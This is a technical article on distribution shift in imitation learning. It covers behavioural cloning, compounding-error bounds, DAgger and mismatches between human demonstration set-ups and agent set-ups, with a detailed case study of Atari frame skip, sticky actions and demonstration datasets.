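# Distribution shift between human demonstrations and agent play in imitation learning

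## What imitation learning assumes about its data, and where recording breaks the assumption

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a program that plays a video game, learns a task by copying recorded behaviour, usually a person's. It suits tasks that are easy to demonstrate but hard to specify. For example, anyone can demonstrate grasping an object, but it is difficult to write a numerical reward that would lead a robot to grasp well (Foster, Block and Misra, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, 2024).

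Imitation learning assumes that the recorded person and the agent face the same task under the same conditions, but often they don't. The person may have played at a higher frame rate, used a controller with more buttons than the agent can press, or heard footsteps that the agent's input leaves out. These differences affect the training data and, through it, the agent's behaviour. They are separate from the better-known problem that an imperfect agent drifts away from the demonstrated play through its own mistakes.

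### Behavioural cloning

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, stored as a sequence of observations and actions: o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on. In a game, an observation might be one frame of the screen, and the action the set of buttons that the player held down during it. A policy is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to an action. Behavioural cloning trains the policy by supervised learning, much as one trains an image classifier, with the observation as the input and the person's action as the correct label. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write the simplest version of the objective as

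maximise over π: Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

The sum runs over every observation-action pair in the demonstrations, and π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability that the policy π assigns to the action the person took. A policy scores well when it assigns high probability to the recorded actions, with a large penalty for any action to which it assigns almost none. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, researchers often minimise the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions instead, as *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin et al., 2021) does.

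Neither objective includes the environment or a score for doing the task well. Training splits the recordings into pairs of situation and action, and the sum doesn't include what happened after each action. The rules of the game matter only indirectly, by determining which situations the person got into and therefore which pairs exist.

### Policy-induced shift

Supervised learning normally assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that a policy violates this assumption by acting, since its actions influence what it observes next. One small steering error puts a car slightly nearer the kerb than any recorded driver came, the next prediction is a little worse, and the car drifts further from the recorded driving. This is policy-induced shift, in which the agent's own errors take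 it to situations that the demonstrations do not contain.

A policy can therefore have a low error on the recordings and still be useless. Wen and colleagues describe a car that waits at a red light and pulls away when the light turns green. In the recording, the driver repeats the previous action at every step except one. A policy that always repeats the last action makes only one mistake on this data, but on the road it never moves.

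Ross and Bagnell's bound puts a number on the danger. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the human with probability ε in the states that the human visits. Write J for the expected total cost and h for the human's policy. Then

J(π) ≤ J(h) + εT²

The first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with probability at most ε at each. After a mistake, the agent may be in a state that no human visited, where ε no longer limits its chance of error, and it can incur the full cost on every remaining step. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T × ε × T. This bound is tight in the sense that, in some problems, the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

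*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. In training the previous item is always correct, but at test time it is the learner's own last prediction, so one mistake leads to others. For a sequence of length T and an error rate of ε, the expected number of mistakes is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/4ε + 1/2. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent. Doubling the length to 200 steps nearly quadruples the expected number of mistakes, to about 17.7.

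The same paper introduced the standard remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). It runs in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to the data, retrain, and repeat.

For a policy with error ε in the states it visits itself, the bound becomes J(π) ≤ J(h) + uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with T, but if a single mistake is fatal, u can be as large as T and the bound grows quadratically again. DAgger's guarantee also needs an expert who can label any state the learner reaches, a number of rounds that grows roughly with uT, and a policy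 class in which some policy fits all the collected labels well.

Ross and colleagues tried this on *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game in which the kart can fall off a floating track, with a human supplying the steering. Training on more laps of human driving did not reduce the falls, because the laps were much alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no examples of getting free.

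Foster and colleagues later showed that plain cloning with the logarithmic objective above can achieve linear growth in T without any relabelling, if the expert is deterministic and the same network chooses the action at every step. When the expert's feedback is noisy, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) argues for labels on the learner's own states. Foster and colleagues' main analysis also assumes that the policy class contains the expert's own policy. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), a study of control tasks in which the learner has only partial observations, found that a clone's losses depended strongly on the length of the task, and tentatively attributes this more to policy classes that cannot represent the expert than to a shortage of data. This assumption matters particularly for human recordings, because if a person's action responds to something the agent cannot observe,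 or to an earlier frame, then no function of the agent's current observation can reproduce the person's policy, however large the network.

### Recording mismatch

Policy-induced shift would arise even if the person and the agent used the same setup. Recording mismatch is a difference between the setup in which people made the demonstrations and the one in which the agent acts, so it exists before the policy makes any errors.

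Roboticists have long known much of it as the correspondence problem. *Robot Learning From Human Teachers*, by Chernova and Thomaz, defines this as the problem of mapping between a teacher and a learner who differ in sensing, body or mechanics. For example, a robot's camera registers changes differently from a human eye, and its gripper applies force differently from a hand. An older framework, summarised on a DSD wiki page, splits the problem into two mappings. The first concerns whether the dataset holds exactly what the teacher experienced, and the second whether the learner would observe and execute what the dataset holds. A recording can fail at either one. For agents that play games or control robots through an interface, it helps to divide the differences further, into the clock, the delay, the action space, the observation and the transition rule.

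Human demonstrators and agents can differ in how often they act. A person playing a game at 60 frames per second can change buttons on any frame, while an agent may decide only once every few frames and hold its choice in between. *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026) explains that generating actions at a lower frequency than the demonstrations, but executing them at the demonstrations' frequency, speeds up the physical motion. Targets meant for 15 steps per second require four times the velocity when sent at 60.

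Problems also arise when one agent decision has to replace several human ones. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, merged consecutive commands in recordings of a simulated robot arm to make it work faster. The arm's controller can move at most 5 centimetres per control period, and many merged commands exceeded that limit. On a task that involves picking up a can, speeding the data up by factors of 1.5, 2 and 3 made 30%, 60% and 72% of the training pairs physically impossible before any policy had acted. The retrained policies succeeded 87%, 60% and 1% of the time, compared with 92% at the original speed. When Li and colleagues merged commands only where the sum stayed within the limit, success was 96%, though the data then ran only 1.25 times as fast. Success depended on where in the task the impossible commands fell as well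 as on their share of the data.

Because people take time to react, a button press responds to something that appeared earlier, but the recording pairs it with the frame on display when the press arrived. Lazzati and colleagues found evidence consistent with this delay in Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with human demonstrations. Their model predicted a person's action better from the observation ten steps earlier than from the current one. If people had responded only to the current observation, it should have been at least as informative as any earlier one. The result shows that people's actions depend on the past, and reaction time is a natural explanation, though perhaps not a complete one. The agent may also have a delay between its observation and the moment its action takes effect, and there is no reason for the two delays to match.

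The action space is the set of actions that a player or agent can send. An analogue stick gives a continuous range of steering values, so if the agent can only steer left, right or straight on, each recorded value must be rounded to one of those three. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), the error from rounding adds to the error from having too few demonstrations, and in the worst case both grow with the length of the task. Even infinite data would not remove the rounding error.

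The observation is what the player or agent receives through the screen or speakers. If the person has more information than the agent, copying can fail badly. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) illustrates this with a room of doors. A teacher who knows which door hides the best reward opens it at once. A student without that knowledge sees the teacher open different doors at different times and learns to pick doors in the same proportions, so its policy averages over the hidden information. Worse, an uninformed player should look for clues first, which a well-informed teacher never demonstrates. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) treats this missing exploration as the central problem.

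Finally, the environment may follow a different transition rule, so the same action in the same state leads to a different next state. This can happen when the game version or physics settings differ, or when a motor responds differently.

### Why a perfect copy still goes astray

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study this last case with two environments that share everything except their dynamics, and the argument is short enough to give here in simplified form. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that the environment of the recordings moves from state s to state s′ after action a, and Q(s′ | s, a) the same for the agent's environment. Let pₜ(s) be the probability that the human is in state s at step t. Then

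pₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ pₜ(s) h(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

with the sum over all states and actions. Now give the agent a perfect copy of h. Its states follow

qₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ qₜ(s) h(a | s) Q(s′ | s, a)

The two distributions may start out equal (p₁ = q₁), but they will generally differ from the second step on, even though the copying error ε is zero throughout.

Let δ be the largest value, over all states and actions, of Σ |Q(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)|. Each step adds at most δ to the gap between the two distributions, so the gap at step t is at most (t − 1)δ. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the total cost of the same policy in the two environments differs by at most δT(T − 1)/4. This bound is also quadratic in T, with δ in place of ε. More recordings lower ε but do not change δ, which depends only on the two environments. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang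 and colleagues, 2020) proves a related bound for methods that infer a reward from the demonstrations and then optimise it, so these methods do not avoid the problem either.

Suppose pressing "right" moves a character 4 pixels in the recorded game but 3 in the agent's. Every person who walks right from position 0 passes through 4, 8 and 12, while the agent passes through 3, 6 and 9. However many recordings of that walk we collect, they contain no actions for the agent's positions. Goel and colleagues point out more generally that if the expert visits entirely separate states in the two environments, even infinite labelled data from one cannot determine what the expert would do in the other. Even if the network correctly guesses the human's habits at position 9, those habits were formed in a game with 4-pixel steps, and a person playing the agent's version would soon change them.

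The imitator may be unable to reproduce some recorded behaviour. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes one method that handles this with an inverse dynamics model, which infers an action from what happened before and after it. The model returns "None" for a transition that the imitator cannot produce. Goel and colleagues instead let the agent stop, which limits the harm but leaves the task unfinished. Their algorithm needs only the states that an expert visits in the new environment, without the actions. It compares several policies that all fit the demonstrations and halts at the first state where they disagree.

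The transition rule also depends on how often a player can act. An agent that holds each action for four frames faces a different rule per decision from a person who can act on every frame, even if both play the same game program.

### What expert relabelling can repair

DAgger collects its labels while the learner acts in its own set-up, so it is a good way to correct for a changed transition rule. The agent reaches positions 3, 6 and 9, and the expert says what to do there. The expert has to know what works under the new rule, and u has to be small.

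Relabelling only partly repairs the mismatches in clock and action space. The expert can choose from the agent's own actions at the agent's own decision interval, so the labels need no conversion. But relabelling cannot give the agent finer control than it has, so it cannot supply a correction that the task requires between two decisions.

Whether an expert's reaction delay enters the new data depends on how the expert labels it. Live labelling adds the same delay, but the delay largely disappears when the expert labels still frames or slowed-down video. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) mentions an earlier recommendation to show experts slowed-down video. A delay on the agent's side remains under either labelling method. The analysis in *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022)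 allows for a performance loss relative to an undelayed expert even when the delayed learner imitates perfectly, though the two policies are more alike when the expert's is smoother.

Relabelling does not help when the expert observes more than the learner, because each new label still reflects the expert's extra knowledge, and the learner averages it out as before. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) describes this problem with a teacher program that has access to the full state, where two situations that call for different actions can look identical to the learner. Its system gives the learner a history of past observations and a plan made before the robot starts. The other option is to restrict the expert to what the learner can observe.

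Asking people to label a learner's actions also creates a new recording mismatch. Someone who labels a learner's run does not see the effect of the action they suggest. In a pilot by Laskey and colleagues, ten people taught a robot to separate one object from a group. After 60 trajectories, policies trained on retroactive labels succeeded 40% of the time, against 60% for those trained on ordinary demonstrations. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) examined the problem in driving. The original DAgger passes control back and forth between person and policy, which can feel to the driver like a lag in the steering, and people adapt to lag. HG-DAgger lets the driver take over when the car gets into trouble and keep control until it is safe, and it records labels only during those stretches. In simulated tests, it learned faster and more stably than DAgger.

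### Set-up and skill

Human demonstrations differ from one another, and from what an agent could do, in ways unrelated to equipment. In the same robot-arm experiments, cloning on the can task succeeded 92% of the time with data from proficient operators and 55% with data from operators of mixed skill. Both datasets used the same simulated arm, controller and clock, so there is no recording mismatch between them and the gap has to come from the demonstrations themselves.

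A demonstrator's style can be just as visible in the data. Li and colleagues report that human operators used between a third and two thirds of the movement the controller allowed, while a machine-generated policy on the same tasks used nearly all of it. The set-up determines the limit, but the slower pace is the operators' style. Reaction time is harder to classify because it is also a property of the person, not the equipment. It counts as recording mismatch here because even an expert's actions respond to earlier frames, so it misaligns the data in the same way however well someone plays.

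In principle, one can separate the effects of a player's skill or style from those of the set-up by changing either the player or the equipment and keeping the other fixed. Few datasets allow this comparison, because a new source of data usually changes both. Replacing the people with a program doesn't solve the problem. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on synthetic and human demonstrations and concluded that synthetic demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones. Set-up and playing style also affect each other. For example, someone who plays over a slow connection learns to play cautiously, and that caution then looks like personal style in the recording. The distinction matters in practice because one can filter out weak players, but a mismatched set-up affects even the best player's recordings.

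## Atari: people play at 60 frames a second, agents decide 15 times a second

The Atari 2600 is a home console from 1977. Its games have been a standard test for learning agents since 2013, when researchers released the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). ALE runs the games in an emulator, sends the picture and score to a program, and receives joystick commands back. In 2015, the deep Q-network (DQN) became the first algorithm to reach human-level play on a large share of these games. Agents now play most of them at or above the best reported human scores after hundreds of millions of frames of practice, according to the *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) by John Carmack, a game programmer who founded the AI company Keen Technologies.

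Atari is a good first example of recording mismatch because the person and the agent play the same simple game with the same joystick commands. Most of the differences between them come from a few settings, and we can calculate the effects of several of these with arithmetic.

### The agent's set-up and the player's

Most researchers kept DQN's settings. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues used them in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) for agents trained on human play. The table compares these settings with the conditions for a person playing at a keyboard.

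| | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 84×84 pixels, grey | 160×210 pixels, colour |
| Memory | the last four observations | whatever the player remembers |
| Decisions | one every four frames, 15 a second | a key can change on any frame, 60 a second |
| While deciding | the emulator waits | the game keeps running |
| Start of a game | after up to 30 random "do nothing" actions | when the player starts it |

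People and agents both have 18 possible actions, made up of nine joystick positions with or without the fire button. The agent holds each decision for four frames, which is called action repeat or frame skip. Its four stacked observations are also four frames apart, so they reach back 12 frames, or a fifth of a second. The stack lets the network work out which way a ball is moving, which a single frame does not show.

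The Atari console could not always draw every object on every frame, so some games drew an object only on alternate frames and relied on the slow fade of a 1970s television to hide the gaps. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual remedy, which is to merge two successive frames into one. Without this merging, an agent that looks at every fourth frame could miss an object for as long as it flickers, even though a person would see it.

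### What happens to a three-frame tap

Suppose a player taps the fire button for three frames, a twentieth of a second. To train an agent that decides every four frames, we keep the recorded action on frames 0, 4, 8 and so on, and discard the rest. What survives depends on when the tap began:

| Player holds the button on frames | Sampled frame with the button down | Agent's version |
|---|---|---|
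| 0–2 | 0 | held on frames 0–3 |
| 1–3 | none | no press at all |
| 2–4 | 4 | held on frames 4–7 |
| 3–5 | 4 | held on frames 4–7 |

A three-frame tap disappears from the data for one starting position in four. For the other three, it becomes a four-frame press, which starts late in two of them. A tap of L frames, with L below four, is recorded with probability L/4 and then lasts four frames. The average time the button is down is therefore correct, so the damage is easy to miss in summary statistics, but making one jump press slightly too long doesn't make up for losing another jump entirely.

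We could instead count the button as pressed for a whole four-frame block if the player touched it at any point in that block. No tap would be lost, but the taps on frames 2–4 and 3–5 would each span two blocks and become eight-frame presses.

Researchers still sample recordings this way. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares what people and agents attend to in six Atari games, and keeps only every fourth frame of the human recordings to match the agents' steps. The recordings come from Atari-HEAD, a dataset in which people played at no more than 20 frames a second. At that speed, a tap lasting a twentieth of a second covers a single frame, and sampling every fourth frame would miss it three times out of four.

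### Discounting on two clocks

Plain behavioural cloning needs only pairs of observations and actions. Many Atari agents also learn action values, which depend directly on how many decisions the agent makes per second. The action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays well afterwards. A reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is less than 1, so later rewards count for less.

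The discount factor γ is usually set to 0.99 per step. A reward one second away then keeps 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 of its value at 15 steps a second, but only 0.99⁶⁰ = 0.55 at 60 steps a second. For a reward three seconds away, the figures are 0.64 and 0.16. A network that learned its values from frame-by-frame recordings would therefore badly undervalue distant rewards for an agent that decides 15 times a second, even if it fitted the recordings perfectly.

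The discount factor is easy to adjust for this difference in frame rate. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan et al., 2021) shows that repeating each action for d frames is equivalent to playing a different game with discount factor γᵈ instead of γ. To match a discount of 0.99 per four-frame step, the per-frame discount must be the fourth root of 0.99, about 0.9975. The rewards within each step must also be summed using this per-frame discount.

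### Why not run the agent at 60 decisions a second?

Agents learn worse when they decide on every frame, although doing so would preserve every tap and match the rate at which people play. DQN's designers introduced action repeat mainly to save computation, but later researchers found that it also improved the policies, in some games with repeats as long as 180 frames.

Carmack's notes give one reason agents decide less often than people. Games such as *Breakout* benefit from acting at 60 frames a second, but agents learn worse at that rate, even with the discount adjusted. Carmack attributes this to a small action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. A wrong move that lasts a sixtieth of a second hardly matters, because the agent can reverse it on the next frame. The two values are therefore almost equal, and small errors in the network's estimates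 can put them in the wrong order.

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues put bounds on both sides of the trade-off. They define the "price of inertia", Δ, as the most that a player can lose by repeating an action for one extra frame and playing perfectly afterwards. Compared with the best frame-by-frame play, holding every action for d frames then costs at most

Δ × (1 − γᵈ⁻¹) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᵈ))

With d = 4 and γ = 0.9975, this loss is at most about 300Δ, and it is small in games where one extra frame rarely matters. But deciding less often also lowers the worst-case loss from errors in the learned values. If those values are wrong by up to ε, an agent that always picks the action with the highest learned value loses up to 2εγᵈ/(1 − γᵈ) relative to the best play available at its own decision rate. This is about 795ε when it decides on every frame and 198ε when it decides on every fourth.

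The best repeat length depends on the game and on how accurate the agent's values are. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) also chose a repeat of four for *Gotta Learn Fast*, a benchmark built on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, and judged 15 decisions a second more than enough to play *Sonic* well. That may be right for *Sonic*, but the same repeat does some harm in *Breakout*. Someone with human recordings has to choose between an agent that learns well but cannot reproduce some of the recorded inputs and one that can reproduce them all but learns its values less reliably.

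### Sticky actions

The original console had no source of randomness, and early versions of ALE were deterministic, so the same inputs from the same start always gave the same game. An agent could score well by memorising a sequence of button presses without looking at the screen. The random "do nothing" actions at the start were meant to prevent this, but they only vary the starting point. Machado and colleagues note that these actions have no effect in *Freeway*, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road.

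Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions. On every frame, with probability 0.25, the emulator repeats the action it executed on the previous frame instead of the agent's current choice. If the agent switches from "left" to "right", the change takes effect immediately with probability 3/4, one frame late with probability 3/16, two frames late with probability 3/64, and so on. The average delay is a third of a frame. An agent that holds each choice for four frames loses a press only if the emulator repeats the earlier action on all four, which has probability 1/256. By comparison, sampling every fourth frame misses a three-frame tap with probability 1/4.

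To test the idea, Machado and colleagues used the Brute, an algorithm that searches for good action sequences and replays them. With sticky actions, its score fell from 6,909 to 308 in *Asterix* and from 1,432 to 148 in *Space Invaders*, compared with the deterministic games. DQN's scores changed much less, from 3,501 to 3,123 in *Asterix* and from 673 to 687 in *Space Invaders*.

DQN's stable scores don't tell us how a clone would fare, because Machado and colleagues trained DQN separately in each version of the game. An imitator that learns from recordings of the ordinary game and then acts in the sticky one never practises with sticky actions. It faces the kind of change in transition rule that makes even a perfect copy drift. In the earlier bound, δ can be as large as 0.5 because a quarter of the imitator's changes of action arrive late, and the bound then exceeds the maximum possible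 cost within ten steps. This makes it too loose to estimate the actual loss, which depends on whether a late action can be fatal. It can be in *Q\*bert*, where the player hops around a pyramid and dies by jumping off the edge. The people who recorded the ordinary game had no reason to stay as far from the edge as someone who had practised with sticky actions probably would.

"Sticky" actions can also follow different rules in different benchmarks. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, an action arrives one frame late with probability 0.25, but never later than that.

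### The Atari Grand Challenge

*The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) contains recordings of volunteers playing Atari games in their web browsers. They played on Javatari, an emulator written in JavaScript, while progress bars compared their scores with DQN's and the best human player's. The dataset has 2,367 recorded games, about 9.7 million frames or 45 hours of play at 60 frames a second. It covers *Space Invaders*, *Q\*bert*, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Video Pinball* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, which the team chose to range from easy to very hard for DQN.

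Saving 60 pictures a second from every visitor would have been expensive, so the site stored only the starting state and the player's inputs. Javatari is deterministic too, so the team was later able to replay each game from these in an automated browser and take a screenshot of every frame. This method ruled out games such as *Breakout* and *Pong*, which players control with a rotating paddle, because the paddle's signal is noisy and the team found it almost impossible to repeat exactly.

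The agents, however, would play in ALE, which uses a different emulator. Kurin and colleagues compared the two, and the one difference they found was that Javatari's picture sat several pixels higher or lower than ALE's. They moved the images to match and filled the empty border with black. The score could also be far too large at the start of each recording, because the emulated memory was not yet fully initialised, so they set the rewards for the first several frames to zero.

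Both faults are easy to repair, but they could have done real harm. A network trained on shifted images would receive unfamiliar images from its first frame in ALE. An enormous false reward would distort any action values learned from the data. Because the team divided all rewards by the largest one observed, it would also have shrunk every genuine reward to almost nothing. Comparing images can't establish that the two emulators follow the same transition rule. A stricter test would replay the recorded inputs in ALE and check whether the games still match after several minutes.

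Kurin and colleagues trained on the recordings with no frame skip, so the tap problem does not arise here. They used the offline part of the algorithm by Hester and colleagues, which trains action values on the demonstrations alone and pushes the value of the human's action above the others. They then averaged scores over 100 games:

| Game | Trained on all recordings | Trained on the top 5% of games | Random play | Best human game |
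|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Space Invaders* | 125 | 144 | 156 | 3,355 |
| *Q\*bert* | 146 | 545 | 162 | 41,425 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 250 | 418 | 211 | 29,311 |
| *Video Pinball* | 8,823 | 17,775 | 30,368 | 67,150 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 7 | 36 | 0 | 27,900 |

The agent trained on all the recordings scored worse than random button presses in three of the five games. Even the best-trained agents never beat random play in *Space Invaders* or *Video Pinball*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the average score was 36 and the lowest score above zero in the recordings is 100, so most games ended at zero.

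Kurin and colleagues attribute the results to their players' skill. Hester and colleagues had recorded a much stronger *Q\*bert* player, whose demonstrations scored between 80,700 and 99,450, while the volunteers' games ranged from 25 to 41,425. Agents imitating the stronger player averaged 5,134 points, nearly ten times the best result from the volunteers' recordings, although the volunteers had supplied 21 times as much data. In *Video Pinball*, the best volunteers outplayed the other demonstrator, and the agents that imitated the volunteers also scored higher.

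Comparing the filters supports this explanation, because the players change while the emulator, clock and algorithm stay the same. In *Q\*bert*, restricting the data to the top 5% of games raised the score from 146 to 545. Skill clearly matters, although in *Video Pinball* training on the top 25% worked better than training on the top 5%.

The comparison with Hester and colleagues' player is weaker evidence because the two projects also differed in emulator, frame skip and amount of data, any of which could account for part of the gap. The *Video Pinball* results are especially weak evidence, because random play outscored the imitators in both projects.

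Using every frame may also have hurt performance by shortening the history the network could see. Kurin and colleagues used DQN's network, which takes four stacked frames. With no frame skip, the stack spans only a twentieth of a second instead of a fifth. Objects barely move in that time, so their direction is harder to detect. The span is also much shorter than a person's reaction time, so whatever the player was responding to had usually happened before the earliest frame. Nobody tested how much this contributed, but later researchers trained better clones on the same recordings, so the data alone can't explain the first results.

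### Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations

Hester and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, wanted to give a reinforcement learning agent a head start from a small amount of human play. Their algorithm, DQfD, trains a network on demonstrations for 750,000 updates before it plays at all. It combines four losses:

J(Q) = J_DQ(Q) + λ₁Jₙ(Q) + λ₂J_E(Q) + λ₃J_L2(Q)

J_DQ compares the value of an action with the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next state, and penalises any disagreement. Jₙ does the same over ten steps, so that a reward affects the values of earlier actions sooner. J_L2 keeps the network's weights small to limit overfitting. The imitation itself comes from J_E:

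J_E(Q) = maxₐ [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the human's action, and the margin l is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. Suppose the human went left, and the network values left at 5.0 and right at 4.5. The loss is (4.5 + 0.8) − 5.0 = 0.3, and it reaches zero once left's value is 0.8 higher than right's. Without this term, the data would not constrain the values of actions the human never took. The network could overestimate one of them, and J_DQ would spread the error to other states.

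After this phase, the agent plays the game itself. It keeps the demonstrations permanently and trains on a mix of these and its own experience, but applies J_E only to the demonstrations.

The team tested DQfD on 42 games. One person played each game between three and twelve times, for at most 20 minutes at a time. Each game yielded between 5,574 transitions (*Road Runner*) and 75,472 (*Q\*bert*), where a transition is one step of state, action, reward and next state. For comparison, DQN learned from over 200 million frames.

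Hester and colleagues found and repaired one mismatch that has nothing to do with timing. DQN clips every reward to at most 1, so in *Private Eye*, a detective game, it has no reason to prefer an action worth 25,000 points to one worth 10. A person does, and plays accordingly. DQfD therefore uses

r_agent = sign(r) · log(1 + |r|)

This keeps the numbers in a range that a network can handle and preserves their order, but 25,000 points now count only a little over four times as much as 10. The change helps DQfD and its relatives because they learn from rewards, but it doesn't help a pure imitator, which never uses them.

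For comparison, the team also trained a pure imitator by supervised learning on the same demonstrations, with the same network. These are some of the results:

| Game | Human, worst to best | Pure imitation | DQfD |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 17 to 79 | 3.5 | 308 |
| *Pong* | −12 to 0 | −20.4 | 10.7 |
| *Freeway* | 30 to 32 | 22.7 | 31.4 |
| *Q\*bert* | 80,700 to 99,450 | 5,134 | 21,793 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 32,300 to 34,900 | 576 | 4,638 |
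| *Private Eye* | 70,375 to 74,456 | 43,048 | 42,457 |
| *Road Runner* | 8,400 to 20,200 | 8,795 | 50,200 |

Hester and colleagues report that pure imitation scored below the demonstrator in every game. That holds for all 42 games against the demonstrator's best score, but in seven of them, including *Road Runner*, the imitator beat the demonstrator's worst score. DQfD beat the demonstrator's best score in 14 games.

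The imitator lost nearly every point in *Pong* and hardly hit the ball in *Breakout*. In both games, a paddle that arrives a few frames late misses the ball. A timing mismatch would therefore produce this pattern, but so would policy-induced shift, because one missed ball ends the rally and a small dataset contains few near-misses to learn from.

In most games, the imitator could not perfectly predict the person's actions even on the demonstrations it had trained on. Policy-induced shift can't explain this, because the demonstrations contain none of the agent's own actions. A large network would usually be expected to memorise so little data. One likely reason it didn't is that the person acted differently in situations the network could not distinguish. The weight penalty may also have contributed. Hester and colleagues suggest that people may play quite differently from a trained agent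 and may use information missing from the agent's input. They planned to measure these differences in later work.

Demonstrations from a trained agent would avoid the problem of missing information. Hester and colleagues mention an earlier method, Accelerated DQN with Expert Trajectories, that used a DQN agent as the demonstrator. The learner had the same inputs and network as the demonstrator, so it could certainly represent the demonstrator's policy. Training one imitator on human demonstrations and another on agent demonstrations of equal skill would show how much the human set-up hurts imitation. Hester and colleagues ran the older method on their own human demonstrations, so they compared algorithms rather than kinds of demonstration.

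### How fast did the demonstrator play?

Hester and colleagues specify the agent's action repeat but not the frame rate at which the person played or the controls they used. A game of *Freeway* lasts 2 minutes 16 seconds, regardless of how well the person plays. In the results table, the person's five games total 10,239 transitions, or about 2,048 each, which is 15 a second. The five games of *Boxing*, which has a two-minute clock, average 1,688 transitions. That is 1 minute 53 seconds of play at 15 transitions a second, but 28 seconds at 60 a second. The demonstrations must therefore consist of four-frame steps, like the agent's.

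Later work by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, is consistent with this. They reused the demonstrations, which they say came from an expert game tester, and converted them into hours of human time at 15 frames a second.

It is still unclear how the steps were produced. The emulator may have read the tester's controls only once every four frames and held that input in between, as it does for an agent. In that case the recorded actions are exactly what the game received, and the tester played with slightly coarse controls. Or the tester may have played at the full 60 frames a second, and the software may have kept only every fourth action afterwards. Some taps would then be missing from the data while their effects remain on the screen. For example, the character might jump with no button press recorded. This would damage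 J_DQ as well as the imitation, because it would train the network to link the result to the wrong action.

Unlike pure imitation, DQfD also learns from its own play, which gives it some protection either way. It collects transitions at its own rate and with its own controls, and these gradually correct values it learned incorrectly from the demonstrations.

### When the recorded play is weak

Ibarz and colleagues instead used the tester's recordings to train an agent that could not see the score. They trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two short clips a judge would prefer, and the agent tried to maximise the predicted reward. In most experiments the judge was a program that consulted the real score. The agent started by learning from the demonstrations. In one version of the method, the software also created extra labels by pairing clips of the tester with clips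 of the newly cloned agent and always marking the tester's as better.

These extra labels helped in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where exploring is hard and the tester played far better than the agent. They hurt performance in *Breakout*, where the tester averaged 38 points and never used the best-known strategy, digging a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The labels trained the reward model to score play without the tunnel higher.

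In the driving game *Enduro*, the demonstrations hurt the agent's performance even without the extra labels. The tester averaged 641 points. An agent trained without demonstrations reached about 1,600, and one trained with demonstrations and the extra labels reached about 1,200.

These losses come from how the tester played and would remain even if people and agents acted at the same rate. The set-up may still have affected their play. *Breakout* was designed for a rotating paddle controller, which ALE replaces with separate commands for left and right. People may play worse this way than with the original controller, though neither team reports testing this.

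Labels like these also make visual differences riskier. If the human clips had come from another emulator that drew the picture a few pixels higher, the reward model could have distinguished the tester from the agent by the image's position rather than by how they played.

### Recent measurements

Hester and colleagues planned to compare human and agent set-ups on Atari, varying them one at a time, but no one has yet published that comparison. *CR-Eyes* (2026), a model of where people look while they play, comes close to one part of it by reporting scores for both the ordinary game and a version that the player can pause. But its agent learned mostly not to pause, so the scores are weak evidence of how much pausing helps a person.

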